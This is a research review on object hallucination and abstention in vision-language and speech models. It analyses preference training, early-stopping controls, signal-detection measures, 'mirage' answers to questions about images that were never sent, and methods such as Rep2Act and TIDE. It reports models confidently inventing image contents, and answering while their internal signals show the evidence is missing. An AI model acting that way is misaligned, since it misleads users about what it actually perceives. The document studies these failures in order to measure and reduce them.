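*Beyond Saying Less* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in reinforcement learning, a related kind of training in which the model writes captions and a scoring rule rewards or penalizes them. The model was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model newer than LLaVA. When the rule penalized only the hallucination rate of the whole caption, that rate fell to 4%, but the share of real objects named also dropped sharply. When the rule also rewarded coverage, the model named more real objects, but its hallucination rate rose to 17%. Standard methods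 that score whole captions also made descriptions less detailed. Before this training, the model stated about 42 separate facts on average when asked for a detailed description, and two of these methods reduced that to 32 and 24.

Incomplete labels add to the problem. COCO annotators marked only 80 types of object, so a model that correctly mentions a curtain gets no credit for it. In the captions that Long and colleagues examined, COCO's labels covered 2.7 object mentions per caption, while a list of 160 types covered 5.1. If about half of a model's true statements go unrewarded and every detected error is penalized, it makes sense for the model to leave things out.

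### Stopping the base model early

Lee measured how much of the gain from preference training could come from saying less alone. The four trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B learned from different signals: RLAIF-V from the judgments of other AI models, CHAIR-DPO from a reward based on CHAIR itself, CSR from the model's own scores corrected by an image–text matching model, and HA-DPO from captions with hallucinations inserted. All four hallucinate less and name fewer kinds of object than the base model.

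Lee used an end-of-sequence bias to make the base model say less without training it. A language model ends its response by choosing a special end token, which competes with all other tokens at every step. Lee added a constant to that token's score. Suppose that after the third sentence, the most likely next word has a log-probability of −0.1 and the end token has one of −3.1. The model would normally continue, but any bias above 3 makes it stop there. Under greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the highest-scoring token, the biased caption is the original caption cut short.

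Each value of the bias gives the base model a certain object recall and a certain CHAIRi. Together these points form the stopping curve, which shows how often the base model hallucinates when an earlier stop has reduced its recall to a given level. Lee then compared each trained model with the point on the curve that has the same recall:

raw gain = CHAIRi of the base model − CHAIRi of the trained model

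stopping-controlled gain = CHAIRi of the base model stopped at the same recall − CHAIRi of the trained model

stopping share = 1 − stopping-controlled gain ÷ raw gain

RLAIF-V's raw gain is an 11.0-point drop in CHAIRi, from 14.4% to 3.4%. The base model has a CHAIRi of 7.6% when stopped at RLAIF-V's recall, which leaves a gap of 4.25 points. Early stopping therefore reproduces 61% of the raw gain. Lee chose the bias on one half of the images and made the comparison on the other half, to avoid fitting the bias to particular images.

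| Model | CHAIRi | Object recall | Kinds of object per caption | CHAIRi of base model at that recall | Stopping share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (base) | 14.4% | 80.5% | 3.2 | | |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 2.2 | 7.6% | 61% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 2.1 | 6.3% | 77% |
| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 2.2 | 6.8% | 86% |
| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 76.2% | 2.8 | 10.6% | 164% |

HA-DPO's raw gain is too small to give a reliable share. The shares for the other three were 58%, 61% and 74% on a second set of 500 COCO images, and 20%, 64% and 103% on AMBER. The 20% is RLAIF-V's, whose coverage fell by less than two points on AMBER, leaving little for early stopping to reproduce.

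Lee also calculated an F1 score that combines the share of named objects that are real with the share of real objects named. None of the four models improved significantly on the base model's score on either COCO set, and CSR's score fell two points on the second. A fifth model, POVID, which Lee left out of the main comparison, is consistent with these results. Its recall did not fall, and its CHAIRi improved by only 0.7 points, which could be chance.

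Early stopping works so well because captioning models tend to put their false objects late in the caption. The trained models also leave out more of the objects that come late. RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR omit 3% to 7% of the real objects that the base model names in the first third of its list, and 36% to 51% of those in the last third.

*Less is More* (Yue, Zhang and Jin, 2024) found, however, that LLaVA-1.5's tendency to end a caption depends partly on the image. After a given amount of text, the model was more likely to stop if the image was covered with noise, and less likely to if a second image was joined to the first. Ordinary training on very detailed captions weakens this tendency, because it penalizes the model for giving probability to stopping wherever the training text continues. When Yue and colleagues removed that penalty and trained the model further, CHAIRi fell from 15.4%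 to 11.3%, while recall fell only from 77.1% to 74.3%. This was a better trade-off than cutting every caption by a fixed proportion. Lee's constant bias leaves the dependence on the image in place. Part of the stopping share, which is counted as saying less, may therefore come from a base model stopping at a sensible point.

### Fewer objects in equally long captions

Comparing captions of equal length hides most of the effect. When Lee set the bias so that the base model wrote as many words as each trained model, the base model reproduced only 0% to 22% of the gains of RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR. RLAIF-V's captions are slightly longer than the base model's, so matching their length did not require shortening the base captions. At equal recall, the four trained models' captions are 1.3 to 1.8 times as long as the shortened base captions.

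The extra text is partly repetition. Lee counted the objects mentioned after the first 20 tokens of longer captions. CHAIR-DPO and CSR mentioned objects at 85% to 99% of the base model's rate, but introduced new kinds of object at only 39% to 68% of its rate. Repetition also improves their scores on CHAIRi, which counts every mention. A caption that mentions a real dog four times and a nonexistent frisbee once scores better than one that mentions each once. Repetition doesn't explain the whole improvement, though, because all four models still did better when Lee counted each kind of object once per caption.

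If the trained models had only learned to stop sooner, making them continue should bring back the missing objects. Lee tested this with a negative bias that discourages the end token. RLAIF-V recovered 2% of its lost recall, CHAIR-DPO 9% and CSR 4%. Between 94% and 96% of the object mentions they added were of objects the caption had already named. For example, RLAIF-V added a closing sentence about a bride and groom enjoying their cake, although the caption already mentioned the couple and the cake.

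Given the same image, the base model names about half of the objects that the three trained models miss, so not all of those objects were hard to see. Training therefore did more than make captions end earlier. It seems to have made the models apply a stricter criterion to each object, so that they are less likely to introduce a new one anywhere in the text.

Restoring the missing objects makes the captions less accurate. Lee took the objects that only the base model had named, kept those the base model had been most confident about, and added each to the trained model's caption in a stock sentence. This brought recall to within a point of the base model's, but more than half of the added objects were false. For RLAIF-V, the share of distinct named objects that were not in the image rose from about 8% to 21.6%, compared with 26.9% for the base model. For CHAIR-DPO and CSR, the share ended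 within two points of the base model's. Those two models therefore kept little of their advantage once their recall was close to the base model's, though a better way of choosing objects might have preserved more of it.

### The same shift in yes/no answers

POPE asks yes-or-no questions, so saying less means answering "no" more often. Lee added a constant to the base model's odds of answering "yes" over "no" until it answered "yes" as often as a given trained model. The adjusted base model came within 0.8 points of the trained model's accuracy for all four trained models and all three versions of POPE. The two models gave the same answer to between 94% and 99% of the questions.

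This is weak evidence about CSR, whose share of yes answers had hardly changed. It matters most for RLAIF-V, which answers yes much less often than the base model and scores 3.4 to 5.6 points lower. RLAIF-V appears no better than its base model at telling present objects from absent ones when asked directly. Its slightly higher d′ on the adversarial questions (2.32 against 2.16) need not mean better discrimination, because the base model's d′ also rises, to about 2.35, when Lee moves only its threshold. That small rise must come from the formula's assumption of equal variance.

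Long and colleagues saw a larger drop with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Ordinary DPO raised their combined score for faithful and complete captions on AMBER from 76.5 to 77.7, but accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions fell from 83.9% to 71.8%. The model may have become worse at telling objects apart, or only more likely to answer no. With mDPO, which also trains on altered images, the drop was only one point.

### The same trade without training

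Some methods are designed to reduce hallucinations without preference training, by changing how a model picks its words or by adjusting its internal activations as it writes. In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) tested six of these methods on three open models with about seven billion parameters each. In settings with fewer hallucinations, the models generally also named fewer real objects. The correlation between hallucination and object recall was 0.73 on COCO captions and 0.70 on AMBER. Two methods lowered hallucination while keeping recall steady, but none both lowered hallucination and raised recall. Two others, which favor words that the image makes more likely, produced fuller captions with more real objects and more false ones.

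Fazli and colleagues call this pattern risk suppression. They also ran the models on MMStar, a set of multiple-choice questions designed to require the image. Better use of visual evidence should have raised scores for fine-grained perception, but only two of 18 combinations of method and model gained more than a point on those questions. One method raised LLaVA-1.5's mathematics score by 6.4 points and lowered its science and technology score by 10.4, which looks more like disruption than better use of the image. The team did not measure the use of visual evidence directly, and they present risk suppression as a description of the scores, not an explanation of what happens inside the models.

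In an example from *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026), the unmodified model described a kitchen with a refrigerator, which was there, and an oven, which was not. Light fine-tuning combined with changes to a few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, removed the oven from the caption and kept the refrigerator and the sink. But the new caption was also shorter and less fluent.

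These methods don't learn from preference pairs, so hallucination and recall can fall together without DPO. This can happen whenever someone adjusts a captioning model and judges the result mainly by the false objects in its captions.

### Learning silence from audio without speech

The training data are easier to separate in speech recognition. Whisper, OpenAI's open model, has an audio encoder and a language decoder that writes the transcript. Given music or background noise without speech, it often writes a fluent sentence such as "thank you for watching". In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) compared the original models with versions that developers had fine-tuned partly on audio without speech, for which the correct transcript is empty. This fine-tuning is supervised, since the model learns from correct answers rather than from pairs of better and worse ones.

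Of these versions, a Malay fine-tune produced words for the smallest share of non-speech recordings, 9.3% of 1,168. But it also recovered only 41.1% of phrases spoken by a synthetic voice. Zolkepli concludes that such training "teaches suppression without teaching discrimination".

That is a claim about d′, and the published rates allow a rough test of it if we count recovering a spoken phrase as a hit and writing words over non-speech as a false alarm. Zolkepli's discussion compares the Malay model with Whisper's large-v3, but its developers built it on turbo, a smaller version, according to the paper's own list of models. The first two rows below therefore use turbo as the starting point.

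| Model | Spoken phrases recovered | Words written over non-speech | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbo | 68.0% | 80.7% | −0.40 | −0.67 |
| Malay fine-tune of turbo | 41.1% | 9.3% | 1.10 | 0.77 |
| Large-v3 fine-tuned without spoken phrases | 51.1% | 15.0% | 1.06 | 0.50 |
| Large-v3 fine-tuned with spoken phrases | 82.7% | 47.8% | 1.00 | −0.44 |

The figures neither confirm nor refute Zolkepli's claim. At face value, the Malay model became much more cautious and also much better at discriminating, which would contradict the claim, but the two rates don't measure the same thing. A hit requires the right phrase, whereas any words count as a false alarm, which is why turbo has an absurd negative d′. If turbo had written something for 99% of the spoken phrases and the Malay model for 55%, both would have a d′ of 1.46 for detecting speech, and discrimination would not have changed. The clips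 also differ. The phrases are short, synthetic and in 83 languages, many of which the Malay model transcribes badly, so some of its misses are transcription errors rather than silence.

Zolkepli's own experiment is better controlled. It compares 33 pairs of fine-tunes of large-v3, each pair with the same settings. One model in each pair learned mostly from clips without speech, plus some ordinary speech. The other also learned from 22,845 clips of synthetic voices speaking phrases that Whisper tends to hallucinate. Adding the spoken phrases reduced the number of words the models wrote for real recordings without speech in 31 pairs and raised the share of phrases recovered in 32. Both changes increase d′, so in most pairs the spoken phrases taught the models something that non-speech alone had not. Part of what they learned may be familiarity with the synthetic voices, which appear in both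 the training and the test clips.

The last two rows of the table come from the pair that includes Zolkepli's preferred model. They use a different collection of non-speech recordings, so they can be compared with each other but not with the rows above. The two models have almost the same d′ but very different criteria. By this measure, the preferred model is no better than its partner at separating speech from noise, but it is more likely to write. It therefore looks better than its partner on phrases alone and worse on non-speech clips alone.

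An image model trained only on blank pictures could do well by declining more often, because its training data would include no clear pictures on which declining is wrong. The models trained without examples of the phrases being spoken were in the same position.

### Gains that remain at equal recall

Early stopping does not reproduce all of the gain from preference training. At equal recall on the two COCO sets, CHAIRi is still 4.3 to 5.0 points lower for RLAIF-V than for the base model, 2.4 to 4.6 points lower for CHAIR-DPO, and 1.3 to 2.5 points lower for CSR. Other ways of making the base model say less might close part of this gap. Asking it for a brief description gives fewer hallucinations than early stopping at about the same coverage, and the difference is clear on AMBER. But even when Lee used the best of several such methods, the base model reproduced only 59% of RLAIF-V's gain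 on COCO and 31% on AMBER.

RLAIF-V also differs from the others in its effect on individual words. Lee gave each model the base model's captions and measured how much training had changed the probability of every object word in them. RLAIF-V made the false objects about a thousand times less likely, on a geometric average, and the real ones about 15 times less likely, a factor of 67 in favor of real objects. When Lee replaced the photograph with an unrelated one, the factor fell to about 2, so most of the preference for real objects depends on the image. CHAIR-DPO's factor is only 1.7, and it is the same with the wrong photograph. CSR and HA-DPO show no positive dependence on the image either.

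So RLAIF-V includes less in its captions and is also more selective about what it leaves out. Its POPE results make this harder to interpret, because the same model is no better at telling present objects from absent ones when asked directly. Whatever it learned about the image applies to writing captions but apparently not to answering questions.

Lingkai Bu and Qian Gao studied a related question in "What does anti-hallucination training buy?" (November 2026). By Lee's account, they cut the base models' captions until recall matched that of preference-trained LLaVA models, then tested how many of the remaining deletions of false objects a small probe could reproduce, beyond random deletions at the same positions. On COCO, the probe accounted for the smallest share in RLAIF-V. Two different methods therefore found RLAIF-V's gains the hardest to explain in simple terms.

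Even where stopping the caption early reproduces nearly all of a gain, training may have produced that gain in another way. Lee checked whether the real objects that the trained models drop are the same ones that the early stop removes. The two sets overlap, but no more than expected given that both tend to come from the end of the caption. Lee makes no causal claim about training, and the study covers one base model, one prompt and only the presence of objects.

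Training can also increase coverage without increasing hallucination. Long and colleagues designed a form of reinforcement learning, SCAPO, that scores each clause of a caption separately. It rewards a clause for naming objects that are in the image, penalizes it if it names any that aren't, and penalizes it slightly if it names no objects. On AMBER, coverage rose from 64.0% to 73.2% while the hallucination rate stayed just under 5%. When they used their own longer list of objects, coverage rose from 50.5% to 69.6% and hallucination fell from 11.8% to 9.4%.

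If the model had only become more willing to mention objects, it would normally also mention more that aren't in the image, so greater willingness alone is hard to accept as an explanation for this. The model may have become better at recognizing objects, or it may have begun to mention objects it already recognized but used to leave out. Its yes/no answers suggest that recognition improved little. SCAPO's accuracy on AMBER's questions was 87.4%, up from 83.9%, but it described each image before answering. The untrained model reached 86.9% when it also described each image first.

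## The view that models register missing evidence but do not report it

A model that describes a photograph nobody sent may still represent internally that the image is missing. If so, preference training would only have to connect that representation to the answer. The best evidence for this view comes from giving a model, before preference training, two different prompts about the same image and comparing its replies with its activations.

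### Answers about images nobody sent

Asadi and colleagues measured mirages with Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories, with no images attached. They sent each question without instructions or any hint that something was missing, adding "Answer based on the image" only where a question also made sense without a picture. A response counted as a mirage if GPT-5 judged that it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty. The frontier models of the time, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages on over 60% of the questions on average.

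The answers were very specific. Gemini 3 Pro read the number BYR 3342 off a Texas license plate and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

The wording of the prompt affected how often models gave mirages. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models gave them 90% to 100% of the time. Chat interfaces produced fewer mirages than the programming interfaces that developers use, until the researchers wrote "Number of attachments: 1" before the question. No image was present in any of these cases, so the shifts look like changes in how readily the models answer, although the false note about an attachment is also misleading evidence.

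When there is no image, the input contains no image tokens, so a language model could easily compute that something is missing. Phantom-0 can't show whether any model does, because it records only the response text.

Asadi and colleagues also ran four frontier models on six standard benchmarks with the images or video frames removed. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. This is less alarming given how much accuracy a model can keep by guessing. On VQA-RAD, which has only yes/no questions, a model that normally scores 75% would keep two-thirds of that by answering at random. The share of accuracy kept also varied widely. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32% without images and 69% with them, by the paper's counts.

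Much of the accuracy that remains without images comes from patterns in the questions. The researchers fine-tuned a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions without the X-rays, and it outscored the frontier models and radiologists on the held-out test. When researchers control the phrasing, this accuracy nearly disappears. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports that six open models answered 40% to 69% of its basic questions correctly with the image and 5% to 9% without it. High scores without images are therefore better evidence about the benchmarks than about what the models register.

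### Telling the model that the image is gone

Asadi and colleagues also told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked it to make its best guess and give its reasons. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of 30 academic subjects, better in five and the same in two. They suggest that the model answers cautiously when told there is no image, but when not told, it behaves as if it had one and picks up on more hidden patterns in the questions.

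If GPT-5.1 had already been treating the image as missing, telling it so should have had little effect. The drop is therefore evidence that no internal sign of absence was guiding its answers, though such a sign could still have existed without influencing them.

Even the evidence for two ways of working is thin, because the added sentences announced that the image was missing, invited a guess and asked for reasons, and any of these could lower accuracy. One could separate these effects by announcing the missing image without mentioning a guess, or by asking for a guess while the image is still there. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that their account of the mechanism is an inference and needs to be tested on the model's internal representations.

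### Mirages in later models

Newer models have not clearly improved. OpenAI removed the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts, and counted how often its models attempted an answer (*Update to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). GPT-5.1 attempted one about 34% of the time. GPT-5.2 did so 54% of the time when the prompt left the form of the answer open, and 88.8% when the prompt set strict rules such as "Only output an integer".

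OpenAI attributes part of the increase to GPT-5.2 prioritizing strict instructions over abstention. If the strict and loose prompts are otherwise alike, this supports the view that models can register missing evidence without reporting it. GPT-5.2 declined to answer nearly half the questions under the loose instructions, so it had some way of detecting that the charts were missing, and the strict instructions mostly stopped it from reporting this.

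Two later tests also include blank and unrelated images. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0% for 14 models. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports rates of 45% to 88% for ten models before any corrective training. Neither test used Phantom-0, so these rates can't show a trend. Few figures are available for the largest models released since.

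A missing image can also change a model's answers without making it abstain. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), Qwen3-8B and several other models answered "no" to all 300 yes/no questions without the image, although "yes" was correct for half of them. The paper warns that quirks of generation or scoring may explain such extreme results. If the effect is real, removing the image made these models switch to a fixed answer instead of reporting that something was missing.

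### Asking whether the question can be answered

*From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) compares what models do unprompted with what they can do when asked. Its benchmark, VAD-R, uses unedited photographs, half of them paired with a question that can't be answered from the photograph. One question asks for the number on a distant blue billboard, which is too small and blurred to read. In about half of the unanswerable cases the relevant detail is too small or unclear, and in 44% something hides it (a question can have more than one problem). VAD-R is harder than Phantom-0 because the model always receives a relevant image.

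He and Chen gave each model the 300 test questions in two ways. In direct answering, they prompted the model with only the image and the question, then used another model, Qwen3.6-27B, to classify whether the response declined to answer for lack of evidence. In explicit judgment, they asked the model whether a viewer could reliably answer the question from the image alone, and allowed only yes or no.

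Eight open models declined 11.4% of the unanswerable questions when answering directly, but called 78.0% of them unanswerable when asked whether they could be answered. For three closed models, the figures were 16.3% and 94.9%. One of these, GPT-5.4-mini, declined only one of the 63 unanswerable counting questions, but identified all 63 as unanswerable when asked.

Asking the closed models whether a question was answerable also made them reject more answerable questions. They answered 98.0% of these questions when simply given them, but accepted only 68.4% as answerable when asked. Counting an answer or an acceptance as a "yes" makes it possible to compute d′, which measures how well the models tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, and c, which measures how cautious they are about saying "yes".

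| Model | Prompt | Answerable questions answered or accepted | Unanswerable questions answered or accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models, average | Direct | 98.0% | 83.7% | 1.07 | −1.52 |
| | Asked | 68.4% | 5.1% | 2.11 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Direct | 97.4% | 77.5% | 1.19 | −1.35 |
| | Asked | 76.8% | 3.3% | 2.57 | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Direct | 96.7% | 85.4% | 0.78 | −1.45 |
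| | Asked | 38.4% | 1.3% | 1.93 | 1.26 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Direct | 100% | 88.1% | about 1.5 | about −1.9 |
| | Asked | 90.1% | 10.6% | 2.54 | −0.02 |

GPT-5.4-mini never declined an answerable question. This would make its d′ infinite, so its first row uses the usual correction of counting half an error instead of none.

Asking moves the criterion from very lax to fairly strict, which accounts for much of the rise in abstention. It also makes the closed models better at telling the two kinds of question apart, raising sensitivity by at least 1 in every model.

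Patient GY also did better on one task than on another, and one proposed explanation was an unstable criterion, or threshold for answering. By the formula used for him, a true d′ of 2.11 would be measured as 1.07 if the threshold's standard deviation were about 1.7 times that of the noise. The threshold does seem to vary with the kind of question. In direct answering, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 42% of the unanswerable questions about location, but only 6% of those about counting and 2% of those about attributes such as color. Alternatively, asking about answerability may change how a model processes the image, so that some of the discrimination arises only when it is asked. In either case, the ability needed no further training, since the same model answered both prompts.

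How He and Chen built VAD-R probably widens the gap. They began with 4,066 candidate questions meant to be unanswerable and kept the 926 that Qwen3.6-27B confidently confirmed. This favors cases that a strong model can recognize when asked, and makes Qwen3.6-27B's own score of 96.7% on them unsurprising. The labels seem sound, since a human checker agreed with 93 of 100.

The explicit question is about what "a viewer" could tell from the image, so a model can answer it well without knowing anything about itself. Models do worse on questions about their own behavior. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) asked ten models whether restoring a missing input, such as an image, would change their answers, then restored it. In 78 of 80 comparisons the answers changed more often than the models had predicted, and in the other two they didn't change at all.

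### One direction for both prompts

The models' activations also differ between answerable and unanswerable questions before the model writes anything. He and Chen ran 1,226 training questions through two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt. At each layer, they subtracted the average activations for unanswerable questions from the average for answerable ones to get an answerability direction. They then scored new questions by how far their activations lie along that direction.

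They report the quality of these scores as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question scores higher than a randomly chosen unanswerable one. This equals the share correct in a forced choice between the two, where random guessing would get 50%.

The most informative test applied the direction computed from one prompt to activations from the other. In the 3B model, a direction computed from explicit judgments separated answerable from unanswerable questions during direct answering with an AUROC of 90.0%, compared with 92.0% on the explicit judgments themselves. In the 7B model, the figures were 94.0% and 94.5%. So when these models answer an unanswerable question, their activations already differ from those for answerable questions in much the same way as when they correctly call a question unanswerable.

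Asking the 3B model may change little except its criterion. In direct answering, it declined 13.3% of unanswerable questions and no answerable ones, which gives a corrected d′ of about 1.6. When asked, its d′ was 1.36. The AUROC of 90%, measured on a different set of questions, corresponds to a d′ of 1.8. These values are similar enough to suggest that roughly the same information is available in all three cases. The direct-answering figure is uncertain, though, because d′ would be only 1.2 if the model's true rate of declining answerable questions were 1%, which could easily go undetected in a test with 150 of them.

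He and Chen removed questions whose wording gave away the label, but the direction could still track something that merely accompanies missing evidence. The same concern applies to the probes in *Mirage Probes* (2026). The direction may also play no part in the model's choice to answer, even if it separates the questions well. Researchers could test this by pushing a frozen model's activations along the direction and checking whether the model starts to abstain, but He and Chen report no such experiment.

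They also tested an older method that reads the signal even closer to the output, by training a classifier on the frozen model's scores for every possible first token of its response. This classifier labeled 80.7% of the test questions correctly for the 3B model and 87.3% for the 7B model.

When the classifier predicts that a question is unanswerable, the method starts the response with an apology and the word "because", and the model completes the sentence. For the billboard, the 3B model falsely wrote that there was no blue billboard in the image. Across the test, the model was right to answer or decline in 81% of its responses, but only 26% also had the right content. So a model may contain a usable signal that a question can't be answered and still be unable to describe what is missing.

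### Turning the signal into a decision

He and Chen designed Rep2Act to make the internal signal control the response. After two stages of training, the model first writes a single letter, A for answerable or U for unanswerable, then an explanation, and finally an answer or a refusal.

In the first, the vision-language model stays frozen, and a small classifier called the routing head learns to predict the right letter. Its input is the activations at the last prompt token, averaged over the later layers, where the two kinds of question are easiest to tell apart.

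In the second stage, the routing head and a small set of added weights in the model's attention layers train together on four losses:

L = L(text) + L(head) + 0.2 · L(margin) + L(route)

The text loss is the ordinary one for predicting the words of the reference response. The head loss penalizes the routing head for giving a low probability to the right letter. The margin loss acts on the scores v that the model itself gives to the two letters when it is about to write one:

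L(margin) = max( 0, 1 − s · (v(A) − v(U)) )

Here s is +1 for an answerable question and −1 for an unanswerable one. If the question is unanswerable and A leads U by 0.4, the loss is 1.4. It reaches zero only when U leads A by at least 1.

The route loss addresses a different failure, in which the model writes U and then answers anyway. It penalizes the model unless the reference explanation and answer are more likely, by a set margin, after the right letter than after the wrong one. With the margin loss but not the route loss, the letter and the rest of the response disagreed 11% of the time. Adding the route loss reduced this to less than 1%.

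At test time, Rep2Act combines the two estimates:

P(A) = α · P(A from the head) + (1 − α) · P(A from the model's letter scores)

He and Chen set α to 0.5 for the 3B model and 0.15 for the 7B model. The program inserts A into the response if the combined probability is at least 0.5 and U otherwise. The model then writes the rest.

With Rep2Act, the share of test questions that the 3B model correctly answered or declined rose from 56.67% to 86.33%, and the 7B model's share rose from 59.33% to 88.67%. Ordinary fine-tuning on example responses already brought the 3B model to about 77%, so the special losses account for roughly the last third of its gain. Scores on POPE and two other visual benchmarks fell by less than a point. On unanswerable questions from other sources, Rep2Act does little better than chance.

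The published rates also show what kind of gain each method produced:

| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Answerable questions answered | Unanswerable questions declined | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100% | 13.3% | about 1.6 | about −1.9 |
| Fine-tuned on short responses | 98.0% | 28.0% | 1.47 | −1.32 |
| Fine-tuned on short responses with reasoning | 81.3% | 73.3% | 1.51 | −0.13 |
| Fine-tuned on detailed responses | 92.0% | 63.3% | 1.75 | −0.53 |
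| Fine-tuned on detailed responses with reasoning | 88.0% | 65.3% | 1.57 | −0.39 |
| Rep2Act | 86.7% | 86.0% | 2.19 | −0.02 |

Each d′ has a standard error of about 0.2, so the four fine-tuned versions are hard to tell apart from one another or from the original. Fine-tuning mostly moved the criterion. Rep2Act also raised sensitivity, but it declined 13% of the questions it should have answered.

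As this view predicts, the classifier that reads the frozen model's first-token scores did about as well as Rep2Act's decisions on the same test questions. For the 3B model, the classifier had an AUROC of 90.7%, compared with 93.0% for Rep2Act. For the 7B model, the classifier did better, at 95.8% compared with 93.8%. Rep2Act's higher sensitivity on these questions therefore seems to come mainly from bringing the responses into line with information that a simple classifier could already extract, rather than from a new ability.

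### Why aligning the internal signal barely helped

He and Chen first tried a more direct method. Both prompts share an answerability direction, so they trained the 3B model so that each question's position along that direction when the model answers directly would match its position when the model explicitly judges answerability. Adding this training to a version that had already learned to write A or U raised the share of correct decisions only from 76.67% to 77.33%.

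This is partly because the training signal for this alignment depends on the distance between two internal scores, not on whether the model chose the right letter. Training on it can push activations along the direction without changing the relative scores of A and U. The margin loss acts directly on the scores of A and U.

He and Chen also measured how far the average activations move when the prompt changes from answering to judging. At the last layer, the shift has a length of 10 along the answerability direction and 91 at right angles to it. They suggest that the larger part, which aligning the projections leaves unchanged, reflects the change of task, including whether the model is preparing a yes/no reply or an open answer.

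There may also have been little left to align, because the direction already separated the questions well in direct answering. The model answered them anyway, which is equally consistent with the signal being present but poorly connected to the response and with the direction being a by-product that the model's decision never uses.

### Why models answer anyway

He and Chen hypothesize that models learn to answer even when their hidden states indicate that the evidence is insufficient, because both instruction tuning (training on example requests and responses) and preference training mostly reward giving an answer. They don't test this by comparing models before and after either kind of training.

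Their results suggest that the problem can arise without preference training. LLaVA-1.5-7B, the base model for the preference-trained models that Lee examined, declined only 0.7% of unanswerable questions when answering directly, but called 49.7% of them unanswerable when asked whether they could be answered. Preference training can also make models more cautious, as it did when Lee's models became more reluctant to name objects. Its effect on abstention presumably depends on which responses are marked as preferred in the training data.

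Text-only models show a similar gap, even when the prompt invites them to abstain. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave five reasoning models mathematics problems with missing or faulty information and told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. The models did so for only 17% to 54% of the unanswerable problems. Some invented the missing figures, while others kept reasoning until they ran out of space, sometimes after noting that the problem lacked information. The lack of an option to abstain therefore doesn't fully explain why models fail to do so.

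Probes trained on these models' activations distinguished answerable from unanswerable problems with over 80% accuracy in most cases by the end of the reasoning, but were less accurate early on. A model's written doubts become part of its input as it reasons, so the later probes may partly be detecting those doubts. This makes the result weaker evidence than He and Chen's measurement, which was taken before the first word.

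But Liu and colleagues also improved abstention without retraining the models. Their method monitors a model's activations for signs that a problem is unanswerable and intervenes during reasoning to make abstention more likely. For the weakest model, abstention on unanswerable problems rose from 16.9% to 60.9%, while accuracy on answerable ones fell from 62.0% to 60.9%.

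## The view that training on missing images teaches the difference

Most training data pair each question with the picture it is about, so a model never gets an example of what to say when the picture is missing. If that is the problem, developers could solve it by adding such examples. The best evidence that this works comes from TIDE, the method in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*. TIDE first uses contrastive training, in which the model learns to match a question to the right image among several, and then supervised fine-tuning on correct responses. Neither stage is preference training, so TIDE shows what a model can learn from missing images, but not whether preference pairs would teach it the same.

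### Why ordinary training tolerates ignoring the image

Ordinary training penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. For a model that makes full use of the image, the lowest possible average penalty is H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty about the answer A that remains once the question Q and the image V are known. For a model that ignores the image, it is H(A | Q). The difference is

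H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

which is the conditional mutual information, or how much the image says about the answer beyond what the question already says.

Suppose 95% of the school buses in the training questions are yellow and the rest are white. A model that ignores the picture and gives "yellow" a probability of 95% has an average penalty of 0.20, while a model that identifies the color perfectly has a penalty of zero. If half the buses were white, a model that ignored the picture would have an average penalty of at least 0.69. The more predictable the answers are, the less ignoring the images adds to a model's penalty.

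Even a model that uses images well gets no guidance about missing ones, because the loss has no term for how it responds when an image is missing. The paper suggests that such a model behaves as if it were averaging over the images that usually accompany the question. This would explain why mirages are so specific, and why medical ones lean toward alarming findings, since images tend to be collected because they show something noteworthy. But the averaging is an assumption about how models generalize, not a result of the theory.

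The researchers also gave five models 4,751 questions from ten sources, with and without the images. The images raised accuracy by 77 percentage points on scanned documents but by only one point on a set of medical exam questions. Across the ten sources, the models answered without an image more often where the image improved accuracy less (a correlation of −0.87). This fits the theory, but the format of the questions may explain it, since the correlation is only −0.07 among multiple-choice questions and −0.05 among open-ended ones. The theory is also about training data, and these are test questions.

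### One question with four images

TIDE's training set has 3,000 questions from the same ten sources, which range from chest X-rays to documents and video frames. Each question appears four times: with its own image, with a black rectangle, with a wrong image from the same source, and with a wrong image from another source. The target response is the correct answer for the question's own image and "I can't answer this question from this image because it is blank." for the black rectangle. For the two wrong images, the response says that the image doesn't show what the question is about. The second stage trains a small set of added weights in the language model on 3,200 random draws from these 12,000 examples.

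The first stage is based on the theory. For each candidate image v, the theoretical version computes how much that image raises the probability of the correct answer a:

advantage(v) = log p(a | q, v) − log p(a | q, blank)

It then rewards the model when the right image has the highest advantage among five candidates. A model that ignores images gives all five the same advantage, so it can't get its loss below log 5, or about 1.61.

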